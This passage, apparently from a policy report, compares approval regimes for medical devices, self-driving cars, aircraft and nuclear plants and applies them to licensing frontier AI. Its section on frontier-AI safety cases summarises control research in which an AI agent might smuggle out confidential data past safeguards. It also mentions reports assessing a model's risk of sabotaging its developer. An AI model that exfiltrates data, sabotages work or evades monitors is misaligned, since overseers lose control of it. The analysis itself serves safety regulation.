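Retinal software takes one kind of image and gives one of a few answers, whereas a language model accepts any text and may answer the same question differently each time. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's view that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for the usual testing on a representative sample to be practical.

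The FDA has cleared at least one device that contains a language model, through 510(k). Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, which helps adults with diabetes manage their insulin, in December 2025, and that the company announced this six months later. The company presents UpDoc as the first cleared software with language models that talk to patients. But according to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's summary describes a tool that collects readings and symptoms in conversation and then carries out dosing instructions that a physician has defined, so the model doesn't decide the dose. That may be why MedTech Dive still reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that UpDoc builds on diabetes tools the FDA had already authorised, and that its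 clearance doesn't establish a general route for language-model products.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It does not change policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal powers to act on its ideas. The agency suggests grading risk both by how much the software does by itself, from offering information to acting without supervision, and by how bad the consequences of an error would be. It would then assess a device's competence in a way loosely inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. The device would first take standard tests of medical knowledge and safe behaviour. Its competence would then be confirmed clinically, for example by running it alongside doctors without affecting care, or by having it talk to people acting as patients.

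Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, regards this as ordinary device testing under new names. Lenz notes that the FDA's paper calls for acceptance criteria fixed in advance but doesn't explain how a maker should derive them for a product whose outputs vary. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

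Change control is harder when the device maker does not own the model. A company that builds a medical assistant on another firm's language model may find the model updated overnight. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, under the FDA's approach, the device maker must evaluate the finished device and the underlying model does not get a separate approval. The agency asks what contracts or technical controls would help device makers notice updates and respond. It also proposes that model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device makers to cite. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments had arrived by November and that they offered competing advice.

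### Predicate drift

Small differences between each device and its predicate can add up, so critics of 510(k) fear that a chain of clearances can end in a device very unlike anything anyone has tested. Suppose each new retinal detector may be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. If the first detects 87% of cases, the fifth successor could detect only 77%, even though every device passed its comparison.

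A chain of predicates can also continue after its first device is recalled. In 1999 Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, a mesh sling for urinary incontinence, because it had injured patients. By then the FDA had cleared another company's sling partly because it resembled ProteGen, and that sling became a predicate for others. Some chains began with an untested device, because the 1976 law that created the 510(k) route let makers use devices already on sale as predicates.

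The starting evidence for AI devices is often thin as well. Siontis and colleagues studied 903 AI devices, 877 of which were cleared through 510(k) (reported in RAPS 2025). For almost a quarter of the 903, the public summary stated that the maker had done no clinical performance study.

Defenders of equivalence have a stronger case with software, because a company can run a new version on the images from an old trial, whereas it can't put a new hip joint into that trial's patients. This comparison is also more precise than a new trial would be. If two versions give different results for 12 of the same 1,000 photographs, any difference in their performance on that set comes from those 12, and specialists can review each one. Two separate trials the size of IDx-DR's could easily miss a difference of several percentage points.

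Congress has also limited drift in change plans. If a predicate has a plan, a new device must match the version that the FDA authorised, before any of the planned changes. The margin in the intensive care example is also measured from the original device, so ten updates together could not lower sensitivity by more than 2 points. This protection lasts only until the FDA clears the modified device in a new submission. That device can then serve as a predicate itself, which makes it the new baseline.

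Old images show only the patients and cameras of their time, and a company that tests every version on the same set will gradually fit its software to that set. Even so, the objection is much stronger against comparison with the previous version than against comparison with a fixed, thoroughly tested reference. A regulator that wanted the savings of equivalence without the drift would keep the original reference and update the test data.

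### Successors and variants of frontier models

A licence for a frontier model could include a change plan, which might give the developer permission in advance to correct errors, reduce needless refusals or compress the model to cut running costs. Before each release, the developer would test the new version for dangerous capabilities and resistance to misuse, using questions it had kept out of training, and compare the results with those of the model that the regulator first licensed. A version whose results fell outside the agreed margin would not be released. Every permitted change would need the full set of tests, because a change meant to reduce needless refusals, for example, may also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

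The best argument for such a plan is that a full review of every version could make the public less safe. A developer that finds a way around its model's safeguards should fix the safeguards the same day, but requiring a new application first would keep the faulty version in use. Lighter review of small changes would also free the regulator's few experts to work on new models.

The EU already has a rule of this kind. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a provision for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Developers who follow the code are expected to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, but they can skip this step if they demonstrate that a model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply (encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They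 also don't have to publish summary safety reports for such a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

The test resembles substantial equivalence. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, beyond a small margin of error, and the developer must not know of any other difference likely to raise the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, so it can't simply point to a rival's product, as a company can under 510(k). But the developer makes the comparison itself and doesn't have to wait for clearance, and the test includes nothing like a change plan that a regulator approves beforehand.

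The benchmark condition restricts the exemption to models whose capabilities are no more dangerous than the reference model's. A smaller or cheaper variant may qualify, but a company's next flagship usually won't, because it is built to do more.

The FDA treats new abilities in much the same way. In its intensive care example, the maker retrains the program to detect emergencies better and finds that it can now also predict them. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission before it can add prediction to the device's stated uses. The maker in this example has noticed the ability and wants to advertise it, but a frontier model that has gained the ability to help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if its developer hasn't noticed, and no developer would list that as a use. A licence would therefore need triggers for full review that do not depend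 on the developer's claims, such as a higher score on a test of dangerous capabilities, access to new tools or a large increase in training.

Even those triggers would miss an ability nobody thought to test. Risk can also rise without any change to the model. If a developer licenses a model for use on its own servers and later releases its weights, the technology is the same, but users can now remove the safeguards.

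Equivalence to an earlier product is also only as informative as the evidence about that product. Developers of IDx-DR's successors could rely on a trial that measured its error rates. If nobody knows how likely the first licensed frontier model is to contribute to a catastrophe, proving that a successor is equivalent shows only that the risk has not grown, and the size of the risk remains unknown.

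## Automated vehicles: a reasoned safety argument and monitoring on the road

The makers of the first self-driving cars had no approved predecessor to compare them with, and they could not test the cars over enough miles before release to show that they would cause no more deaths than human drivers. Vehicle regulators therefore use the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. They combine it with audits of the company and monitoring of the cars on the road.

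Supporters of this approach argue that any list of tests is limited, because engineers can tune a car to pass fifty set manoeuvres and the regulator still learns little about how it handles others. In a safety case, the maker has to explain why its tests, simulations and design together cover the situations the car will meet, and the regulator can challenge any step. The explanation also has to stay true after release, so evidence from the road can overturn it.

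### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving with matching technical requirements, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how their legal force differs. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea use this system. A Global Technical Regulation is a template, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law. The United States, China and Canada belong to the agreement that covers these templates.

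The template has existed since 24 June 2026. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026), a record kept by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that each party should then start its own procedure for adopting some or all of the text, and that a party that cannot do so should explain why in writing.

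Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026), as depositary of the underlying agreement, notified the member countries on 30 July, which opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of those countries object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force the same day. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, will not be bound by it.

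Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed them for. They apply to a car that drives itself on motorways and then hands control back to a person, and to a taxi without a steering wheel. Both kinds of vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

The rules don't define that standard numerically. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds no measurable thresholds in them and quotes, for example, a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A July 2026 proposal for the accompanying guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves each maker to explain how it applies that concept. One maker might simulate a driver with a fixed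 reaction time and show that its car avoids every crash that this driver would avoid. Another might list what careful drivers do, such as slowing down near a school, and check that its car does the same. The proposal does not rank one method above the other, so an approval authority will have to judge the maker's interpretation of careful driving as well as the car. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

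### What the maker has to show

No authority can inspect every line of code, so the rules also require it to examine the company. The maker must run a safety management system, which consists of its own procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring hazards, and open it to audit. A company that loses minor reports from test drivers will probably lose more serious ones, so an auditor might pick one report, such as that the car hesitated on a tram crossing, and check whether anyone reproduced the fault and whether the correction passed its tests before release.

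The maker must also test the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. A simulator can repeat a near-collision thousands of times with small variations, but it contains only what engineers have put into it. Track tests check how real sensors and brakes respond to dummies. Driving on public roads exposes the car to situations the engineers did not anticipate, though few of these are dangerous enough to be informative.

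Because so much of the evidence comes from simulation, the maker has to show that the simulator is credible. It can do this by running the same manoeuvre in simulation and with a real car. If the simulated car stops 4 metres short of a dummy and the real one stops 1.5 metres short, the simulator overstates the margin by 2.5 metres, and a simulated pass with a smaller margin than that is not evidence that the real car would stop in time.

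All this evidence goes into the safety case. The authority reviews it and may ask for demonstrations or further tests. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. China had said earlier that its national rules would add more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises the UN groups' working papers, a British paper of September 2026 found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provisions for assessing them.

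After release, the maker has to monitor its cars and report safety-relevant occurrences. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) details the EU's version of this duty, which has three reporting schedules. The maker must notify the authorities without delay of a collision that leads to medical treatment, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a threshold. It has a month to report a problem that it needs to correct. Once a year it reports on the whole fleet, including the distance and hours driven, so that the authority can calculate how frequently occurrences happen.

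For these reports, the EU rules require a vehicle to record the time and place of each collision, emergency manoeuvre and system failure, along with the software version that was running. An investigator can then tell whether a fault belongs to the current version or to one the maker has already replaced.

Deaths are too rare to serve as an early warning, so researchers look for signs that come before crashes. A European Commission paper of October 2026 tested several measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best of those reported was the distance to the vehicle in front. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving picked at random, this measure ranks the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to show that a fleet is getting worse, but using it to flag individual trips would produce a great many false alarms,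 because nearly all trips are normal.

### "Unreasonable risk" in the EU

The EU has its own rules for driverless vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers automated parking and vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route. It relies on type approval, in which an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle design meets the rules. The maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its safety management system and must submit what amounts to a safety case. Unlike the UN texts, the regulation also sets numerical requirements for particular manoeuvres. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h.

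In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules to add requirements for automated parking, a step towards allowing unlimited sales of cars with that feature. Other driverless vehicles remain under a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations of each type per year. This cap limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect.

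The amendment did not change the definition of "unreasonable risk". Risk is unreasonable if its overall level, for people inside the vehicle and around it, is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" that provides a similar service under similar conditions, within the limits of the operational design domain. Matching human drivers is therefore enough, but the comparison must be with those driving under similar conditions. Suppose taxis injure 2 people per million miles across a city but 1 per million on its wide, dry streets. A robotaxi that drives only on those streets and injures 1.5 people per million miles has a lower injury rate than the average taxi, but it raises the risk on the streets it uses.

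The manufacturer has to make this comparison for the vehicle's operation as a whole and for each safety-relevant scenario. A vehicle that prevented many rear-end collisions but hit more cyclists than human drivers do would pass the overall comparison but fail the one for scenarios involving cyclists.

A footnote to the performance requirements gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Ciuffo and colleagues, writing for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, stress that this is only an example. The maker sets its own criterion and must justify it to the authority. That criterion may use deaths per kilometre or per trip, or no number at all.

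An hourly death rate is easier to judge when converted to a rate per mile. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 10 million hours is 250 million miles, so the footnote's limit of one death per 10 million hours would be 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate. For a shuttle that averages 10 miles per hour, the limit would be one death per 100 million miles, two and a half times as high.

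Nobody could demonstrate this rate by driving before approval. By the rule of three, that would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, a full year's quota for one type, would need about five and a half years to drive that long at ten hours a day per vehicle. The footnote can guide the design of a safety case, but the evidence has to come from simulation, from more common, milder events, and from reasoning about how those events lead to deaths.

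The weakness of this scheme is that it lets the maker choose. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that accident statistics mix careful drivers with reckless ones, and that the data may be too coarse for a particular set of streets. They suggest that makers compensate by choosing a stricter threshold, but the regulation does not require this.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the comparison with human drivers into law. The government must issue safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The second aim goes beyond the EU's definition, which a vehicle could meet without making roads any safer.

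The Act also requires each authorised vehicle to have a company that takes legal responsibility for how it behaves when it drives itself. A person behind the wheel is generally immune from prosecution for that driving. A company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives false information. This matters for safety cases in particular, because the reviewer depends on what the company chooses to disclose. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

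The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that a vehicle complies with federal standards and the regulator, NHTSA, may check afterwards. No federal standard covers automated driving, so a company whose car meets the ordinary rules on brakes, lights and airbags needs no federal finding that the car can drive itself. NHTSA requires crash reports and can investigate and seek a recall, as it did after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Some states also require permits.

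American law makes it hard to adopt the UN approach, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. This is one reason Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases and safety management systems.

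Self-certification gets useful products onto the road sooner and spares the government from judging arguments it may not understand. But the public bears the risk of a bad design until enough has gone wrong for investigators to notice.

### One branch of a safety case: turning across traffic

A full safety case may have hundreds of branches. One could cover the unprotected turn. In countries that drive on the right, this is a left turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back.

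The claim might be that, within the operational design domain (here, city streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, without snow or fog), the car's left turns carry no more risk than those of a competent and careful driver. Ciuffo and colleagues use the same manoeuvre to show why the domain matters. A car confined to motorways would never need to make the turn, so its maker could leave out that branch of the safety argument.

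The argument breaks the claim into parts that engineers can test. The car has to detect oncoming vehicles early enough, judge their speed, start only when the gap is long enough, and cope if another driver does something unexpected.

How long a gap is long enough? Under the EU regulation, oncoming drivers should not have to slow down at all. If heavy traffic makes that impractical, they must still be able to stop with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and moderate braking of 3 m/s². A driver at speed v who reacts after a time ρ and brakes at a rate β covers vρ before braking and v²/(2β) during it. Dividing the total distance by v gives the time that the driver needs in hand:

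ρ + v/(2β)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, this comes to 1.5 + 13.9/6, or about 3.8 seconds. If the turn itself takes 3 seconds, the oncoming car must be at least 6.8 seconds away when the turn begins, which is about 95 metres. If the oncoming car is speeding at 70 km/h, it must be about 150 metres away. The maker therefore needs to show that the automated car's sensors can detect an oncoming car from at least that distance.

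The evidence in a safety argument could include track tests in which the sensors detect cars and motorcycles at 160 metres, a million simulated turns, and 30,000 turns on real streets in which no oncoming driver had to brake hard. By the rule of three, the street tests put the rate of forced hard braking below 1 in 10,000 turns, with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,500 cars that each made 20 such turns a day could still force oncoming drivers to brake hard three times a day. Few of these incidents would end in a collision and fewer still in a death, but the street tests do not show how many would.

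To get from there to very low rates, the maker may use redundancy. Suppose the camera misses 1 motorcycle in 1,000 and the radar also misses 1 in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both will miss only 1 motorcycle in a million. Ciuffo and colleagues accept such calculations, provided the system's design supports the assumption of independence.

That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. A van waiting to turn the other way can hide a motorcycle from the camera and the radar at once. If this happens to 1 motorcycle in 10,000, the car will miss motorcycles at least a hundred times as often as the calculation implies. Tests on an empty track would never reveal this, and the simulator would reveal it only if an engineer had thought to put a van there.

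A reviewer who spots the gap can ask for tests with a van. The maker could also program the car to creep forward until it has a clear view, or remove junctions with a blocked view from the operational design domain. Removing those junctions would make the car somewhat less useful but would require almost no new evidence.

The whole branch also depends on detection and decision being separate parts of the system. Some newer cars use a single AI model for everything from camera image to steering. A Japanese paper of October 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, warns that it is hard to see how such a system reaches decisions, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. The maker of such a car could still test complete turns, but would struggle to show why a failure seen once will not happen again.

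### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that their system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In the example above, a team that wanted approval could cite the 30,000 uneventful turns as evidence and blame a near miss beside a van on the motorcyclist's speed, and every sentence in its safety case could still be true. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that nobody had carefully compared safety cases with the alternatives.

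Her objection has a precedent in the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and that its writers had assumed from the start that a type with over thirty years of service must be safe.

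Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter, focusing them on the main risks and calling them "risk cases". Defenders of the method add that a company that chooses its own tests is just as eager to pass them, and that a written argument at least lets others see and challenge its assumptions. Many safety engineers now list the reasons for doubting each claim, which they call defeaters, and record how they answered them. "A waiting van may block both sensors" would be a defeater for the turn.

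The EU regulation provides for some outside challenge to the maker's safety argument. The authority selects functions to test on a track, simulates faults in individual components, and tries scenarios such as objects that are hard to detect. But it only spot-checks the argument itself, and it starts from the maker's own documents. So the reply to Leveson holds only if somebody with enough skill, time and independence is assigned to look for flaws in the safety case. A company that merely fills in a template is still subject to the bias Leveson describes and gains none of the benefit of making a safety argument.

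### Software updates

A safety case describes one version of the software, but a maker may release a new version every few weeks. The EU deals with this mainly by checking the maker's procedures. Under an older UN rule, Regulation No. 156, the maker has to show that it can manage updates safely, and it uses an identification number to link each software version to an approval. It must also work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, go back to the authority before releasing it. It would have to do this to shorten the minimum gap for a left turn from 6.8 seconds to 6, but not to correct the spelling of a street name.

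Deciding which updates need new approval is harder with AI, because retraining a model to recognise scooters may slightly change how it handles everything else. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that makers run an "AI management system" in addition to their systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover training data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use. Regulators would not need special tests for AI products or have to reapprove each updated model.

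The Dutch proposal goes further than the FDA's change plans for medical software, because authorities would rely on the organisation that makes the changes rather than on a list of changes agreed beforehand. Corrections would reach the road quickly, which is valuable when the existing version has a dangerous fault. But a well-run company can follow every procedure and still release a worse model. Authorities could also require that no update do worse than the approved version in a fixed set of scenarios, which would catch some of these cases.

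The UN groups have not decided how to handle updates or single-model driving systems. Both are on the agenda of a new working group, which was due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of frontier models write safety cases too. Each would state an objective, such as keeping a particular risk below a set level, and give the supporting argument and evidence. It would also define its scope, which serves the same purpose as an operational design domain. For example, a case for a model that answers vetted chemists on the developer's servers would not cover the same model with unrestricted internet access.

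*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that AI advisers that have earned trust judge it to be safe. Incapability is the easiest to support with tests, but the argument fails once a model acquires the dangerous skill. The developer then has to rely on the other three kinds, and researchers know much less about how to support those.

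Later work has filled in parts of the scheme. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that works inside the company that built it and might try to smuggle out confidential data. A red team tries to get the model past the safeguards. The case rests on three claims: that the red team drew out the model's full ability, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the test to real use. The first claim is as open to error as the assumption about the two sensors. If the model can find a route that the red team overlooked, the measured rate of successful attacks is too low.

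*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes monitoring after release in its safety argument. Red teams estimate how much effort it takes to get around a model's safeguards, and the developer uses that figure to estimate how much misuse the safeguards prevent. If experts needed 40 hours to get around the safeguards before release and users later start doing it in four hours, the argument no longer holds and the developer has to act.

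Developers have begun to write documents of this kind about real models. In 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging the company's work and so contributing to a catastrophe. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and accepted its overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Anthropic published another such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

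Before accepting such a case for a licence, a regulator would need to see how the developer compiled its list of possible harms, because the argument can be sound for every hazard listed while a serious one is missing. The regulator would also need the raw test results, including the failures, and enough access to run its own tests. The developer should have to state in advance what would invalidate the case, such as a new tool for the model or an easy way around its safeguards, and commit to reporting any such development within days.

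An automated car can detect that heavy rain is taking it outside its operational design domain and pull over. AI models are harder to keep within the conditions that a safety case assumes. A model often cannot determine whether a person asking about a toxin is a chemist, and once its weights are public, anyone can run it outside those conditions. A safety case for an open-weight model would therefore have to hold for every use people could make of it with the safeguards removed.

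Many frontier models also reach the public inside other companies' products. Vehicle regulators face a similar situation when one firm develops the driving system and another builds the car. A British paper of October 2026, again in GlobalAutoRegs' summary, considers approving the driving system separately, so that regulators would not have to reassess it for every vehicle. However, the paper expects problems with suppliers that withhold information and with unclear legal responsibility. A company that builds an AI agent on another company's model would have the same problems completing its own safety case.

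Regulators can judge a carmaker's safety case against a familiar standard, the careful human driver. They have no comparable standard for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they would have to decide for themselves what probability of it is acceptable.

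## Aircraft and nuclear plants: numerical limits on the chance of disaster

Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical limits on the probability of catastrophe they will accept. If AI were regulated the same way, society would set a tolerable probability of disaster, and a developer would get a licence only if it could show that its model's risk was below that limit. Governments would then choose the level of risk in public, and engineers would know what to aim for. In both aviation and nuclear power, though, approval depends less on the number than this suggests.

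### One in a billion flight hours

US rules require that any catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, this means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Milder failures may be more frequent:

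| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to do all its tasks reliably | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

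1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Both the tenth and the hundred were rough assumptions. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under these rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) works out what the limit means for a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once. If each aircraft had 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average.

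Besides meeting the numerical limit, designers must satisfy the FAA that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. They must assume that any single part can fail on any flight. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Safety goals for reactors

Nuclear regulators set limits on the probability of several stages of an accident. The most common measure is core damage frequency, the probability per year that a reactor will have an accident that damages its core. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) surveyed different countries' figures in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* and found that many set 1 in 10,000 for existing reactors and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, the world would have a core damage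 accident every 25 years on average. The total risk therefore depends on the number of reactors as well as the limit for each one.

Other numerical criteria cover the risk to people nearby. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the objective that a neighbour's risk of sudden death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from other accidents, and it set a similar objective for cancer. The Netherlands sets stricter limits for deadlier accidents. An accident that kills n people, for n above 10, may have a yearly probability of at most 1/(1,000 × n²), which is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths.

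Countries differ in whether they set numerical risk criteria for nuclear plants and in how binding those criteria are. The Dutch figures are limits, the American ones are goals, and regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set none. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the 1986 policy did not allow the goals to be the sole basis for a licensing decision, because the NRC considered the uncertainties in risk calculations too large. Plants had to comply with detailed engineering rules, and the goals helped the agency judge whether those rules were strict enough.

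An optional American licensing route now gives risk calculations a larger role. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The route makes probabilistic risk assessment central, and applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

Britain combines numbers with a duty to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a mining death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For people living near a new nuclear facility, the yearly risk of death should be below 1 in 10,000. The regulator generally stops pressing for improvements once the risk is below 1 in a million. Between those two levels, the operator has to keep looking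 for improvements worth making.

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people, and a second water supply would cut this to 1 in a million. Over 40 years, the supply would save 0.036 lives on average. If a life saved is worth £2 million, the benefit is £72,000. The operator would probably have to install the supply if it cost £100,000, which is only slightly more than the benefit, but could decline if it cost £10 million.

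### A small fault tree

To calculate whether a design meets its target, engineers draw a fault tree. They put the disaster at the top and work down to the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all happen to cause the disaster, they multiply the probabilities. As with the automated car's camera and radar, this is valid only if the failures are independent. If any one failure would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

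Suppose that a reactor loses its main cooling once every ten years. Two backup pumps should then start, and either can cool the core by itself. Each fails once in 1,000 demands. The core overheats only if both fail:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 per demand

If a safety system is needed once every ten years and has a 1 in a million chance of failing each time, the probability that it fails when needed is 1 in 10 million per year. That is a hundredth of what many regulators allow a new plant for all accidents together.

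Now suppose that one in 20 pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a technician who puts the wrong oil in each. This shared cause adds

1/20 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000 per demand

The total is now about 51 in a million, roughly fifty times the first result, and this one sequence accounts for half of the plant's yearly limit. Adding a third identical pump would hardly help. It would reduce the chance of all three failing independently to one in a billion, but the technician would put the wrong oil in that pump too.

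A single cause can disable several backups at once. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami knocked out all but one of the available emergency diesel generators. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. Two pumps that use the same oil would therefore break the single-failure rule if losing both would be catastrophic, regardless of the probability calculated in the fault tree. Engineers also check the aircraft zone by zone for supposedly separate systems that one fire or leak could destroy together.

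### Why testing can't show one in a billion for software

A fault tree needs a failure rate for every part. Engineers can measure the rate for a pump by starting many pumps many times. Software fails when it receives an input that its designers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, and every copy fails in the same way.

Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours of testing, or some 340,000 years, by the rule of three. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, makes a similar calculation for a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On one test computer, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average.

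Fixing bugs as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause failures most often tend to turn up first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

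They then ask what a clean record is worth to someone with no other evidence. If a program has run for a time T without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. Even after a billion failure-free hours, the chance of a second billion is only even. Anyone who is confident of a rate of one failure per billion hours after a feasible amount of testing must have been nearly as confident before the tests began.

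Programs written by separate teams could back one another up like the pumps, but their failures may not be independent. In an experiment that both papers cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

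Testing can't establish independence at the required level either. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

### What regulators accept for software

Regulators cannot measure the failure rate, so they examine how the company wrote the software. The FAA calls this "development assurance". It accepts it for systems too complex to test exhaustively, and expects more rigour where a failure would do more harm. Under DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, developers write down each requirement and trace it to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the most critical software, people who did not write it must do much of the checking.

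Testers of this software must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if a program sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, one pair of tests must show that changing only the height changes whether the alarm sounds. Another pair must show the same for the wheels.

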